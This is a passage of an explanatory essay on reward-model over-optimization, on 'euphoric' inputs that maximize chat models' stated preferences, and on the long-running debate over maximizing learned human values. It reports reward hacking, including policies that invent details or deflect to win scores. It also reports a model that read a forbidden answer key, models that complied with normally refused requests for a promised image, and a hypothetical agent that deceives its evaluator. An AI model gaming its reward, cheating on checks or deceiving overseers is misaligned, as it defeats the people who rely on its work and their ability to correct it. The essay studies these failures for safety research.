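Since 99.9 percent of the outputs are unchanged, average quality stays about the same, unless the true goal also has heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome, an enormous score with no real improvement, catastrophic Goodhart. They note that other policies also have high penalized scores, and that which one results depends on the course of training. An algorithm that learns from sampled answers will almost never sample an output with probability 10⁻¹⁸, so it would have to reach such outputs through less extreme ones. *On Goodhart's law, with an application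 to value alignment* (2024) adds that if errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, score and goal can be negatively correlated among the highest scores.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether the scores of real reward models have heavy tails. They used two open models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores for the Llama texts were close to Gaussian. Starling's scores for the random tokens were harder to classify but showed no clear sign of heavy tails.

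A token search against Starling also found no text that would raise the average reward enough to justify the added KL divergence. Its best text scored only 1.9 points above the average Llama text, and it was so improbable that producing it 1 percent of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence while raising the average score by about 0.02. The strings that Zhang and colleagues later found score far higher, but they are also much longer. If each of their roughly 2,000 tokens were as improbable as those in Kwa and colleagues' text, producing them 0.1 percent of the time would add about 20 nats and raise the average score by 0.03 over GPT-5's answers, so a KL penalty would impose a large penalty for a small gain in reward.

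But a policy can also create heavy tails as it trains. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) trained policies to exploit a reward model at the level of raw tokens. Under a KL penalty, the distribution of scores developed a heavier upper tail than a Gaussian has. The optimized score kept rising, while the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell. Replacing KL with the Rényi divergence reduced both problems.

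For an order α above 1, *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives this divergence as

(1/(α − 1))·log Σ P(x)^α·Q(x)^(1−α).

Rényi divergence of order greater than 1 increases much more than KL divergence when a policy makes a very rare output common. At order 4, the policy that gained 1,000 points with a KL divergence of 0.03 nats would have a divergence of 32 nats. Choosing the best of 148 answers gives at most 4.5 nats, slightly more than its KL divergence of 4.0, because best-of-n can't make any answer more than n times as probable as it was.

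### Light tails and low error are not enough

If real reward models have light tails, the fall in the true score in Gao and colleagues' experiments needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty lets an unbounded true value grow without limit when the errors are light-tailed and independent of it. They suspect that the errors in practice are not independent.

Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true value has a standard Gaussian distribution. The score is exact for answers whose true value lies outside the range from −1 to 1. For the mediocre answers inside that range, the score includes Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every true value. Yet answers that score at least 1 have an average true value of 0.74, while those that score at least 4 average only 0.32, because nearly all of them are mediocre answers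 with large positive errors. The paper states that this average tends to 0 as the threshold rises. In fact, it slowly rises back towards 1 but never passes it, because better mediocre answers need smaller errors to reach a high score.

A low error on the training data also doesn't guarantee that the score will match the goal during optimization. Suppose a reward model judges every answer correctly except for one kind of bad answer, which it scores highest of all and which the original model writes once in a billion answers. No ordinary test set would contain such an answer, so the measured error would be close to zero. A policy that writes only answers of this kind has a KL divergence from the original model of log(10⁹), or about 21 nats, and reinforcement learning can move a policy much further than that. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points to several experiments in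 which more accurate reward models did not necessarily produce better language models.

### More comparisons and fresh labels

More preference data delays over-optimization, but with steeply diminishing returns. Aouad and colleagues repeated the 2022 setup with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true goal. They trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then recorded the highest true score that best-of-n reached with each.

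This peak grew in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, the formula explained 99.2 percent of the variation, compared with 57 percent for growth in proportion to M. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies M by 500 but √(log M) by only 1.4. The data for the smallest model can't distinguish √(log M) from log M, which fits slightly better when the labels contain noise, but growth is slow under either formula. The theory also suggests letting the KL budget, which limits how far to optimize, grow with log M. The experiments tested only selection and reweighting among up to 8,192 sampled answers per question, which keeps the policy much closer to its starting point than long reinforcement learning does.

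Developers can also collect new comparisons during training. As the policy starts to produce answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, they label the new answers, retrain the reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to predict that splitting a run into k such rounds would add b·d·log k to the final true score. The second round would add 0.69·b·d, the third 0.41·b·d and the fourth 0.29·b·d.

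Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with small models, again using a larger reward model as the true goal. After one round, policies that had moved more than about 200 nats had negative true scores, worse than at the start of training. After four rounds, the true score stayed positive even at that distance. Most methods improved little after the third round, much as the formula predicts, and some over-optimization remained after the fourth.

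The two most effective choices were training each new reward model on all the comparisons so far, rather than only the latest ones or a sample of fixed size, and restarting the policy from the original model in every round. A policy that continued from its previous state after over-optimizing often failed to recover, even with a better reward model. Restarting breaks Gao and colleagues' assumption that each round builds on the distance already covered, so the results match their formula only approximately.

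### Ensembles, adversarial training and audits

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models, in the hope that they make different mistakes. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes three ways to combine the scores: the average, the minimum, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. If three models score a strange answer 9, 2 and 1, the average is 4 and the minimum is 1, so the policy gains little from an answer that only one model overrates.

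According to experiments reviewed in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), the cautious rules can substantially reduce over-optimization, especially when the preference labels contain mistakes. Ensembles work better when their members come from separately pretrained language models than when they differ only in later training. This fits the finding that reward models inherit preferences from the language models they are built on. But even separately pretrained models share some errors, and no way of combining scores removes an error that every member makes. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, averaging the small reward models from successive rounds worked no better than using the latest one. With larger reward models, both the average and the minimum gave results close to those of training on all the data.

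Another remedy is to look for the reward model's mistakes before the policy does. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to write answers that one reward model scores highly and a second one scores very low:

1. Reward the attacking model with r₁ − λr₂, where r₁ is the target's score, r₂ is the second model's score and λ is between 8 and 12, as long as r₁ is above the target's average for ordinary answers.
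2. Keep the answers on which the two reward models disagree unusually strongly.
3. Pair each of them with an ordinary answer, and label the ordinary one as better.
4. Add about 1,000 such pairs to the preference data, train the target again from scratch, and repeat.

The attack worked on three leading reward models. Human judges agreed that the reward model had preferred the worse answer in 100 percent of cases for an earlier Skywork model and in 83 and 79 percent for two Nvidia models. One model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the question, another to long answers with nonsense in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation.

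After two rounds of retraining, the attack no longer succeeded. Policies trained on the new reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual, but their best results were only slightly better. The procedure took three times as much computation as ordinary training, and adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the results worse, perhaps because the adversarial answers were too similar to one another. The attack also can't find a bad answer if both reward models give it a high score.

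Bukharin and colleagues also explain why penalizing disagreement in an ensemble may not help much. Disagreement between two reward models had almost no correlation with true quality among ordinary answers (−0.05), but a correlation of −0.70 among adversarial ones. Extreme disagreement is therefore a good warning sign, but penalizing ordinary levels of disagreement mostly adds noise.

A remedy that works for one reward model may fail for another. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) trained policies against different reward models and found that each rewarded something it couldn't verify. Policies learned to invent specific details under one and to deflect the question under another. The paper then tested random audits, in which a better judge checks some of the answers and penalizes the policy for bad ones. A penalty of 1 point on half of the bad answers has the same expected size as a penalty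 of 50 points on 1 percent of them. At equal expected penalties, frequent mild audits improved answer quality, while rare severe ones barely changed it. A penalty on length and an ensemble of reward models from different families each left quality lower than with no audit.

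## Inputs that maximize a chat model's stated preferences

Besides training a separate reward model, researchers can ask a chat model which of two things it prefers and fit a score to its choices. Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with 56 models in *AI Wellbeing*, a paper from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. They then searched for texts and images that a model would choose over almost anything else. The text search returned a description of a pleasant afternoon, while the image search returned pictures that look like noise to people.

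The paper calls these inputs "euphorics" and the quantity they maximize "functional wellbeing". It takes no position on whether the models are conscious, and "preference" here means only what a model chooses.

### From choices to a utility score

Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, a philosophical assessment of this and similar studies, describes how Ren and colleagues collected the choices.

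1. Generate transcripts of conversations between a user and an assistant, in more than 300 categories such as office chores, creative projects and abuse.
2. Put two transcripts into the model's context, with labels that make it look as if the model had taken part in both.
3. Ask "Which one of these experiences made you more happy / less sad?" and request only "A" or "B" as the answer.
4. Repeat this for many pairs, and fit a score to the answers.

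The fit treats the value of each experience as a Gaussian quantity. Its mean μ is the utility score, and its standard deviation σ expresses how much the model's valuation varies. If the two values vary independently, the probability that the model chooses A over B is

P = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard Gaussian distribution that lies below z. With means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 1, the model chooses A 76 percent of the time. If both standard deviations are 0.5, it chooses A 92 percent of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula for reward models, by contrast, a lead of 1 always means 73 percent.

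As with reward models, only differences between scores are meaningful, so these choices alone can't show whether an experience is good or only less bad than another. Ren and colleagues therefore located a zero point separately. In principle, comparisons between bundles of experiences can reveal it, because adding a good experience to a bundle should make it more attractive. The table gives some of the resulting scores for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

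| Kind of conversation | Utility |
|---|---|
| Positive personal reflection | +2.30 |
| Intellectual or creative work | +1.32 |
| Coding and debugging | +0.70 |
| Tedious tasks | −0.33 |
| Helping with deception or fraud | −1.13 |
| User in crisis | −1.34 |
| Attempted jailbreak | −1.63 |

Most of this order would seem reasonable to a person. The last entry is odd because a jailbreak is only an attempt to talk the model out of its safety rules, yet it scores below a conversation with someone in crisis.

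Ren and colleagues also trained linear readouts on the internal states of twelve open models to predict these utilities. The readouts predicted 82.9 percent of choices, against 84.6 percent for scores fitted directly to the choices. So a nearly linear readout of the internal state captures most of the information about ordinary choices. But the input that maximizes the readout need not resemble anything natural, because the internal state is a complicated function of the words or pixels.

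### One preference, two search spaces

For text, Ren and colleagues used reinforcement learning to find descriptions that a model would choose in hypothetical comparisons. The description for Qwen 2.5 72B mentions warm sunlight, children's laughter, freshly baked bread, soft grass under bare feet and a loved one's hand. It ends with thirteen short words and phrases, most of them about contentment, such as "safe", "loved" and "at peace". Adding near-synonyms seems to have increased the reward.

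The image experiments used gradients to adjust the pixels of a 256-by-256 image directly. People see only high-frequency noise in the results, as is usual when pixels are optimized without constraints. But one model description listed kittens, baby pandas, hearts and smiley faces. Others mentioned a smiling woman holding a laughing baby, and a lush garden with deer, butterflies and a rainbow.

Only the text search produced readable maxima, but it was also more constrained than the pixel search, so the difference may not be due to the medium alone. A caption in *AI Wellbeing* attributes the idyllic scene to a "feasibility constraint". In *When Will Enough Be Enough?*, a blog post about the paper, theposthumanist writes that this constraint required the text to describe something that could plausibly happen, and that the texts from an unconstrained search did not look human at all.

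Constraining an image search has the opposite effect to removing the constraints from a text search. *Visual Persuasion* (2026) searched for images that vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, would choose more often. It started from ordinary pictures, such as product photos, and allowed only plausible edits, such as changes to the lighting or background. The models chose the edited images more often, and the paper reports that human choices shifted in the same direction. These choices were not about happiness, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the constraint matters more than whether the input is text or an image.

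The models' own descriptions also help explain why they prefer the noise. A model's choice between pictures depends on what it recognizes in them and how it ranks those things. If noise activates the same internal features as kittens and laughing babies, the model is misrecognizing the noise, and its preference is ordinary. Similarly, CLIP gave noise a high match score for "a photo of a bedroom".

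Photographs of kittens should then score well too. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a blog's walk-through of the paper, reports that the optimized images beat the best natural images. The noise may activate features for kittens, babies and rainbows all at once and more strongly than a photograph can, just as the optimized prompts for the "example" unit combined several triggers. Or the noise may also contain something the descriptions leave out. To help decide between these explanations, researchers could replace each image with the model's description of it and measure how much of the score remains, as Hu and colleagues did with soft prompts.

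The walk-through also reports that an image optimized for one model had little or no effect on others. Some of the fooling images of 2014 did transfer, even between classifiers with different designs. Failure to transfer means the exact pixel pattern depends on the details of one network, but the preference may not. Two models could rank kittens equally high even if different noise patterns caused each of them to detect kittens.

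Ren and colleagues also made inputs optimized for distress, and they caution against such research without strong support from the community.

### Effects on measures the search did not optimize

Ren told Gioino (2026), in *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*, that the search optimized only the model's choice between A and B. But after seeing an optimized image, models also rated their happiness higher on a scale from 1 to 7, wrote more positive answers to open questions, and were less likely to end the conversation when they had a tool for doing so.

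A bias toward outputting a particular letter would not explain the higher number on a seven-point scale or the more cheerful prose. Such a bias could be enough for a search on an "A or B" question to succeed, whatever the picture means to the model.

General confusion is also an unlikely explanation, because an image that disrupted the model's processing should have made it worse at mathematics or coding too. According to the abstract of *AI Wellbeing*, euphorics raise functional wellbeing without hurting capabilities, and Gioino reports that the images did not lower performance on standard benchmarks.

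In another experiment, a model chose repeatedly among several options, one of which led to a euphoric stimulus. According to the walk-through, the model had to find out what each option led to by trying it. Gioino reports that models came to choose the euphoric option more than half the time. This shows that the effect lasts beyond a single comparison and can guide learning within a conversation. But this is the least independent test, because the search had already selected the images for being chosen.

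Models also became more willing to comply with requests they would normally refuse if the researchers promised them further exposure to such an image. The walk-through describes this effect as limited, but it means someone could use the image as a bribe.

### How much the agreement proves

Choices, self-reports and sentiment moved together, which Ren and colleagues take as evidence that all three reflect a shared underlying quantity. If the search had only exploited a quirk of the choice question, self-reports and sentiment should have stayed the same or changed at random.

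The linear example shows why a free search makes this test stronger. A search with the right penalty on unlikely inputs raises any measure that correlates with the optimized one on natural inputs, as with a reward score and its true goal, so agreement after such a search only repeats what ordinary inputs had already shown. A free search, which has no such penalty, can raise one measure and lower the other even when they correlate on natural inputs. Agreement after a free search is therefore better evidence that the two measures use the input in similar ways.

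A 256-by-256 color image contains 196,608 numbers, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.002 in magnitude. If self-reports and choices depended on the pixels in unrelated ways, optimizing an image to maximize one should barely change the other. This argument is only approximate because the models are not linear in the pixels, but it makes the result for images stronger evidence of a relationship than the same result for constrained text.

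Agreement on ordinary inputs is weaker. Williams reports an average correlation of 0.47 between self-reports and choices across 42 models, or about 22 percent of shared variance, which is not high for two questions about happiness. The correlation was higher in larger and more capable models, as one would expect if the two measures were converging on the same thing.

It is unclear what shared quantity these measures reflect. They all depend on what the model recognizes in the picture. If it recognizes kittens and a laughing baby, it will probably choose the picture, rate it highly and write cheerfully, and it might also predict that the picture would please anyone else. The measures could then reflect only how pleasant the content is, and nothing specific to the model's own state. Asking the model how happy the image would make a stranger, or a person who dislikes cats, would help separate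 these possibilities.

Williams raises a similar problem for the whole field. A state that tracks good and bad inputs might work like pleasure, but it might also be a preference, a judgment of value, a belief about someone's feelings or part of a role. As Williams notes, researchers at Anthropic found that the internal directions for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 are the same whether the emotion belongs to the assistant, the user or a character in a story. A model might also end unpleasant conversations simply because it has learned which conversations are inappropriate, and this could make it report that they made it sad. The strength of the tendency to end such conversations varied a great deal between models.

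A more direct test would change the internal quantity without changing the conversation. Ren and colleagues did not do this with their linear readouts. Williams describes a later study by Gilg and colleagues in which pushing Gemma-3-27B along a direction for task preference changed its choices as predicted. The same method had no effect in a larger Qwen model. Removing the direction left natural choices almost unchanged, so a direction can control choices when pushed hard but contribute little to ordinary ones.

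*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) uses three tests of a model's state. They are whether several measures of the state agree, whether it predicts behavior outside the setting that produced it, and whether models fine-tuned to shift it still differ from the original when both continue the same conversation. The paper's survey of earlier experiments finds that ordinary inputs produce weaker and less consistent states than interventions inside the model do. In the paper's own experiment with Gemma 3 27B, repeatedly rejecting the model's answers raised several indicators of frustration and increased the rate at which it read a forbidden answer key by 38 percentage points. An experiment like this is better evidence about normal use than a maximizing image, because users actually produce such inputs.

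A commenter on *How's it going?*, a forum post about another study of model welfare, objects that such results are partly arbitrary, since one can adjust a measure to suit a model or steer a model to satisfy a measure. Optimized images steer the model. The objection is weaker for measures that the researchers did not optimize, though they still chose which ones to report.

### Noise, a cozy afternoon and a cure for cancer

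The same results can also be read as showing that the preference has no sensible maximum. The Center for AI Safety's *ML Safety Newsletter 20* calls some of these preferences alien to human values. It reports that language models chose descriptions of mundane scenes, such as a cozy afternoon, over curing cancer. In settings that Ren and colleagues call contrived, models also chose these descriptions over saving a human life. The newsletter concludes that blindly maximizing AI preferences is unlikely to produce outcomes that people want.

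The evidence for images is less clear. The walk-through describes a joint ranking of pictures and statements in which the optimized noise ranked above "cancer is cured" and nearly everything else. Williams, however, writes that Ren and colleagues did not test preferences across different kinds of input. Williams may have meant only the main datasets, but the comparison between noise and a cure for cancer needs more caution than the one between two texts.

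The meaning of such a choice also depends on the question. Choosing the afternoon would be alarming if the model were asked which outcome is better for the world, but much less so if it were asked which experience is more pleasant. Ren summarized the objective as "What do you prefer, A or B", which could mean either. Comparing a picture with a statement is also hard to interpret, because the model receives the picture itself, while the sentence about cancer only describes an event. The choice of a pleasant text over a human life is harder to excuse in this way, unless the model treats both options as fiction.

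We can learn little from the size of the lead. With standard deviations of 1, an option that wins 99 percent of its comparisons is ahead by 3.3 and one that wins 99.9 percent is ahead by 4.4, but the two would often have the same record in 100 comparisons. Once an input beats nearly everything, its exact score depends heavily on the assumption that the distribution is Gaussian.

The two readings are compatible, because the search may have raised a quantity that several kinds of behavior share, and that quantity may still be a terrible thing to maximize. The utilities rank ordinary conversations in an order that people would mostly recognize, but among all possible pixel grids, the highest utility goes to an image that no person would value. Agreement between a model's choices and its reports doesn't bring either closer to what people want, because none of the measures includes people's judgments.

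### Whose preference the search maximized

Jeff Sebo, who directs the Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy at New York University, told Gioino that it is unclear whether AI systems have any welfare. Even if they do, their expressions of feeling may come from playing a helpful assistant and representing what that character would feel. Sebo warns against taking the character's apparent interests at face value without asking what, if anything, is good or bad for the system behind it. As a first step, Sebo advises taking functional wellbeing seriously but not yet literally.

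The text about the afternoon somewhat supports this caution. A language model has no body, so a scene with bare feet and a cup of tea describes what would make a person happy. Human writing is full of such scenes, and a model asked to answer as someone with feelings could draw on them. This evidence is not conclusive, because any preference a language model had would probably also come from human writing.

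If the preference belongs to the persona, changing the persona should change the maximizing input. Researchers could test this by repeating the text search with a system prompt that describes a hermit who dislikes children and company. A description of an empty mountain hut would reflect the hermit's idea of happiness. If the search still returned children's laughter and a loved one's hand, that would point to something that doesn't change with the persona.

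## The dispute over maximizing learned human values

The proposal to let a machine maximize a learned measure of human happiness is older than reward models. Researchers have argued about it since 2006, mostly in e-mails, blog posts and comment threads. Much of the argument concerns the measure's maximizing input, which here is a state of the world or a plan for bringing one about. The AI itself searches for this input.

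### Smiles and molecular smiley faces

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a way to make very intelligent machines safe. Simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Their builders would then fix what these machines had learned as the basic values of more intelligent machines, so that human happiness would reinforce whatever behavior caused it. In current terms, the recognizer is a reward model and the more intelligent machine is the policy.

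Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, objected in a 2006 draft book chapter. He argued that if the recognizer responds to a tiny picture of a smiley face as it does to a smiling person, a superintelligence that valued this response might fill the galaxy with molecule-sized smiley faces.

Hibbard (2006) answered in the e-mail *Re: Two draft papers* that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recognizer more accurate than a person, and that tiny smiley faces would certainly not fool it. Hibbard's *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) calls the scenario self-contradictory because the AI would have to be clever enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face.

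The contradiction disappears if the two abilities are in different parts of the AI. A planner predicts the result of each plan, and a score ranks the predicted results. A very good planner would distinguish a molecular smiley face from a person and would still make one if its score was high. Yudkowsky (2006), in a reply to Hibbard's e-mail, says that the AI isn't given its code to review and send back if it does the wrong thing, because "The AI *is* the code." More training while the AI is weak would not help, because it couldn't yet make molecular smiley faces and nobody would have occasion to label one "not a smile".

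Two years later, Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* distinguished telling two things apart from classifying them. A program can tell any two images apart by comparing their pixels, but whether it classifies a new image as a smile depends on the rule it has inferred from labeled examples. In Yudkowsky's example, the training set has three smiles labeled positive and eight pictures of frowns, cats, a boat and a car labeled negative. One rule accepts only human smiles, another also accepts molecular smiley faces, and both classify all eleven pictures correctly. There are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels, and the number of possible rules for dividing them into two classes is 2 raised to that number. The choice among the rules that fit the examples therefore depends on the learning method's preferences, called its inductive bias.

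This count is a weak argument by itself, because it applies equally to cats and dogs, which networks classify very well in new photographs. The networks' inductive bias evidently favors rules much like ours, at least on natural images. The missing labels are a stronger argument. Hibbard was right that engineers could add smiley faces to the training set as negative examples, but they can do this only for objects they have thought of. When Nguyen and colleagues retrained a digit classifier on its own fooling images, the next search found new images that fooled it.

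Tiny errors also matter more if the score counts objects. Suppose the score adds up the probability of "smile" over every object in the world, and a molecular smiley face takes up one cubic nanometer. About 7 × 10²⁵ of them fit into the volume of a human body. Replacing a smiling person with smiley faces then raises the score unless the recognizer gives each face a probability below about 10⁻²⁶. Nobody could test a classifier to that accuracy. A score that averaged the happiness of people now alive would not have this flaw, so the scenario depends on how the score adds things up as well as on what it recognizes.

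Yudkowsky adds that even a perfect recognizer of human smiles would give a powerful AI a terrible goal, since the AI could wire people's faces into permanent smiles. By then Hibbard had revised the design. In his 2004 version, the machine keeps learning what happiness looks like, and agreement from the people it currently recognizes reinforces what it learns. Yudkowsky replied that such an AI could mass-produce things it classifies as programmers saying yes. The revision would help while people control the corrections, but the AI would also be maximizing their agreement.

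### The perfect cat

The danger of maximizing learned human values depends on how much harm a small error in them would do. Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that losing a single component of human values could make the future worthless. For example, an AI that valued good experiences but had no notion of boredom might replay one optimized experience forever.

In *But exactly how complex and fragile?* (2019), Katja Grace doubted that the errors would be of this kind. She argued that removing boredom is one very specific way of being slightly wrong, and that a machine that learned values from data might be wrong in milder ways. Machine learning could already handle human faces, which are also complicated and easy to spoil.

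Several commenters disagreed. One expected any maximizer to find and exploit "bugs" in its model of human morality. Another pointed out that "slightly wrong" assumes a way of measuring distance. Two outcomes that seem similar to people may be far apart in a network's representation, and nobody knows how to write down the measure people use.

A third commenter proposed finding the image that a classifier scores as most cat-like. If it looks like a cat, then by analogy the world that a learned model of values scores highest should also be fairly good. Adversarial examples show that a network's concepts can differ sharply from ours, but the commenter suggested that perhaps only a deliberate attack finds the differences. An AI trying to improve the world is not attacking its own values, so it might never run into those differences. The commenter then quoted Olah and colleagues on the noise that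 unconstrained optimization produces, and wondered whether this had already answered the question.

Tests on ordinary classifiers had already shown that maximizing the score for a class does not produce a recognizable example of it, although some robust classifiers do return recognizable animals. The result also undermines the hope that pursuing a concept would differ from attacking it. Plain gradient ascent on the "cat" score is the same calculation as an attack that pushes an image towards "cat", but without a limit on how far the image may change, so it can produce the same kind of failure without any hostile intent.

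The analogy between cats and good worlds is loose, though. A classifier's labels mark whether a photograph shows a cat, not which of two cats is more cat-like, so its training gives little meaning to the highest scores. A model of values would presumably learn from comparisons between better and worse outcomes. Reward models also learn this way, yet meaningless strings outscored GPT-5's answers on one of them. The search spaces differ too. A pixel search can return any grid of numbers, whereas a planner can return only outcomes it expects it can cause. This excludes many strange inputs, but not molecular smiley faces, which are physically possible.

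### Drawing faces and scoring them

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, used faces to illustrate one of several gaps in the argument that superhuman AI threatens human existence. Faces could be called fragile, since a face without a nose hardly looks like a face, yet image generators don't leave out noses. Grace argued that if networks can learn faces without leaving out anything important, they might learn human values equally well.

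Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, answered on Twitter, "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". When asked to explain, he granted that AIs can work out what a face is, but said that the most face-like thing according to them is not very human.

Commenters disagreed about which image this meant. One commenter set all of a face generator's input numbers to zero, their most probable value, and got a normal face. Others took Soares to mean the discriminator, a second network that helps train the generator by learning to tell real faces from generated ones. One of them predicted that the image it scores highest would look at least as weird as Mordvintsev and colleagues' pictures, but had not tested this.

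There is a theoretical reason to expect strangeness. If real and generated images are equally common in training, and image x occurs with density p(x) among the real ones and g(x) among the generated ones, the best possible discriminator outputs

p(x) / (p(x) + g(x)).

With a perfect generator, p and g are equal, so the discriminator outputs ½ for every face. Training does not constrain its output for images that are neither real faces nor generated ones, so any score well above ½ most likely belongs to such an image. A bizarre maximum therefore would not show that the generator had failed to learn faces, and the objection does not refute Grace's example. But the discriminator would be unreliable for finding good faces.

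A sampler is a model that produces outputs in roughly the proportions in which they occur, so if it makes a bad mistake in one draw out of a million, it does harm only that often. A scorer that guides a search has to be right about every option the search can reach. Suppose one plan in a million is harmful but scores higher than every good plan. If the AI draws n plans at random and carries out the highest-scoring one, the chance of harm is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ.

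| Plans considered | Chance that the AI picks a harmful one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% |

The scorer is equally accurate in every row. Grace's evidence about faces concerns the first row, and Soares's objection concerns the last.

Commenters debated which row describes a useful AI. One who sided with Soares gave the example of writing a really good essay. The most probable essay might be a single word, so finding it wouldn't help. The writer needs a measure of quality that still works when a search optimizes hard for it. Another commenter replied that image generators already combine a model of what images look like with a score for how well an image fits the request, and that an AI could make plans in the same way.

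The first commenter agreed that staying close to natural images prevents nightmarish results, but thought it does so by giving up quality for typicality. Little quality is lost with faces because the training images contain so many of them. The commenter predicted that a generator trained on every kind of image except faces would produce strange faces when guided towards one. Nobody in the exchange reported running this experiment, which would be a fairer test of Grace's analogy than either the average face or the face the discriminator scores highest. The commenter also thought that most good futures would look strange to us, so a planner that stays close to the familiar could not reach them.

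Sampling also turns into searching when the request is demanding enough. A comment on Zack M. Davis's *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024) gives the example of a video game played by pressing buttons at random. Fewer than one run in 10¹⁰⁰ might get past the first serious opponent. If a model had learned the distribution of random runs perfectly, asking it for a successful run would amount to asking it to solve the game. But a million random runs would contain no successes, so the answer from a model trained on them would depend on how it extrapolates. Another comment gives the optimists' reply that asking a model for outputs that meet a condition works very well in practice, even for a picture that can't have been in the training data. The commenter agrees, though, that the danger of truly general AI lies elsewhere. Such a picture usually combines familiar things in a new way, which is much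 less demanding than producing a plan better than any in the data.

### Turner's case against searching for high ratings

An evaluator's worst mistakes matter only if something searches for the inputs that cause them. In November 2022, alignment researcher Alex Turner argued in *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* and related posts that developers should not build agents that search for the plans an evaluator rates highest.

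Turner imagines two children, one who cares about working hard at school and one who cares about doing whatever its mother would rate as working hard. At first they behave alike. As the second child grows cleverer, it has more and more reason to look for ways to get the rating without the work, such as deceiving its mother. The first child has no such reason, because deceiving her would not get any schoolwork done.

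An agent that maximizes evaluations is like the second child. Its planner searches for anything the evaluator will rate highly, so the evaluator must withstand a search by a planner that may be far more capable. Turner thinks it very unlikely that anyone will build an evaluator without exploitable inputs, but says good conduct doesn't require one. People who value kindness can misjudge what is kind, but they don't search for the act that would most fool their judgment. If Turner is right, a learned concept that fails the perfect-cat test can still guide behavior well, provided that nothing pushes towards its bizarre maximum.

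An agent that considers many plans and acts on the one it likes best is still selecting by some internal standard, and the more plans it considers, the more likely it is to choose one it overrates. Turner answers this objection by arguing that values also shape which plans the agent thinks of, and that a thoughtful agent, knowing it can be fooled, will avoid searches likely to fool it. This should reduce the problem but can't remove it, because an agent can't be wary of a flaw it doesn't suspect.

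It is also unclear how to produce the first child rather than the second, since both earn the same praise during training. Turner is clearer about which design to avoid than about which to build. And if searching harder brings better results in the short run, some developers will have an incentive to do it.

Quintin Pope's *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) makes a similar argument, disputing the comparison between AI safety and computer security. Security engineers assume an intelligent attacker from the start. Pope argues that an AI would become an attacker only if its training had already gone wrong, so the main task is to avoid creating one. This supports Turner's conclusion for an AI that shares its developers' aims, but it does not apply to a design in which the planner's only aim is a high score, because that planner will exploit the scorer even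 without hostility.

### Whether better training can remove the flaws

In Davis's dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024), an optimist asks why learning good conduct from data should be impossible in principle when networks have learned text and images that way. The optimist adds that imperfect human ratings need not prevent this, since a network can learn handwritten digits from data with twenty noisy labels for every correct one. The pessimist agrees that networks can learn complex behavior on the training distribution, but says the learned function will have "weird squiggles", inputs that look typical to the AI but not to people, and that a powerful optimizer will find them.

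The digit result is less reassuring than it seems. The network succeeds as long as the correct label is slightly more common than any particular wrong one, so that the errors average out. If people consistently prefer a persuasive falsehood to a dull truth, the wrong label is the most common one, and training on more data will reinforce the error.

*Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues that shows how a flaw can escape testing. They trained a network to tell whether a point lay on a sphere of radius 1 or on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3, in a high-dimensional space. After training on a million points, the network made no errors on 10 million new ones. Yet the boundary it had learned was an ellipsoid that, along most of its axes, cut inside the inner sphere or outside the outer one. The network therefore misclassified some points on the spheres,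 which a search could find even though random testing had not.

Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disagreed in 2018 about whether such flaws can be fixed. Yudkowsky expected that by the time someone tried to build human-level AI with gradient descent, a powerful intelligence would still be able to find squiggles in any competitive network trained that way. Christiano guessed that classifying every altered image correctly takes a larger network and more data than classifying most of them correctly, but that adversarial training would probably work with enough of both. Davis leaned cautiously towards Christiano's view in 2024. Since then, Salvatore and colleagues have found that the most robust networks they tested still accept a far wider range of images than real photographs cover.

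Even complete success with images might not carry over to values. Another commenter on Davis's post objects that adversarial training needs a list of permitted attacks and the right answer for each attacked input. For photographs, researchers permit small changes to the pixels and assume the label stays the same. An AI that rearranges the world is not limited to small changes, and somebody would have to supply the correct judgment of each strange result.

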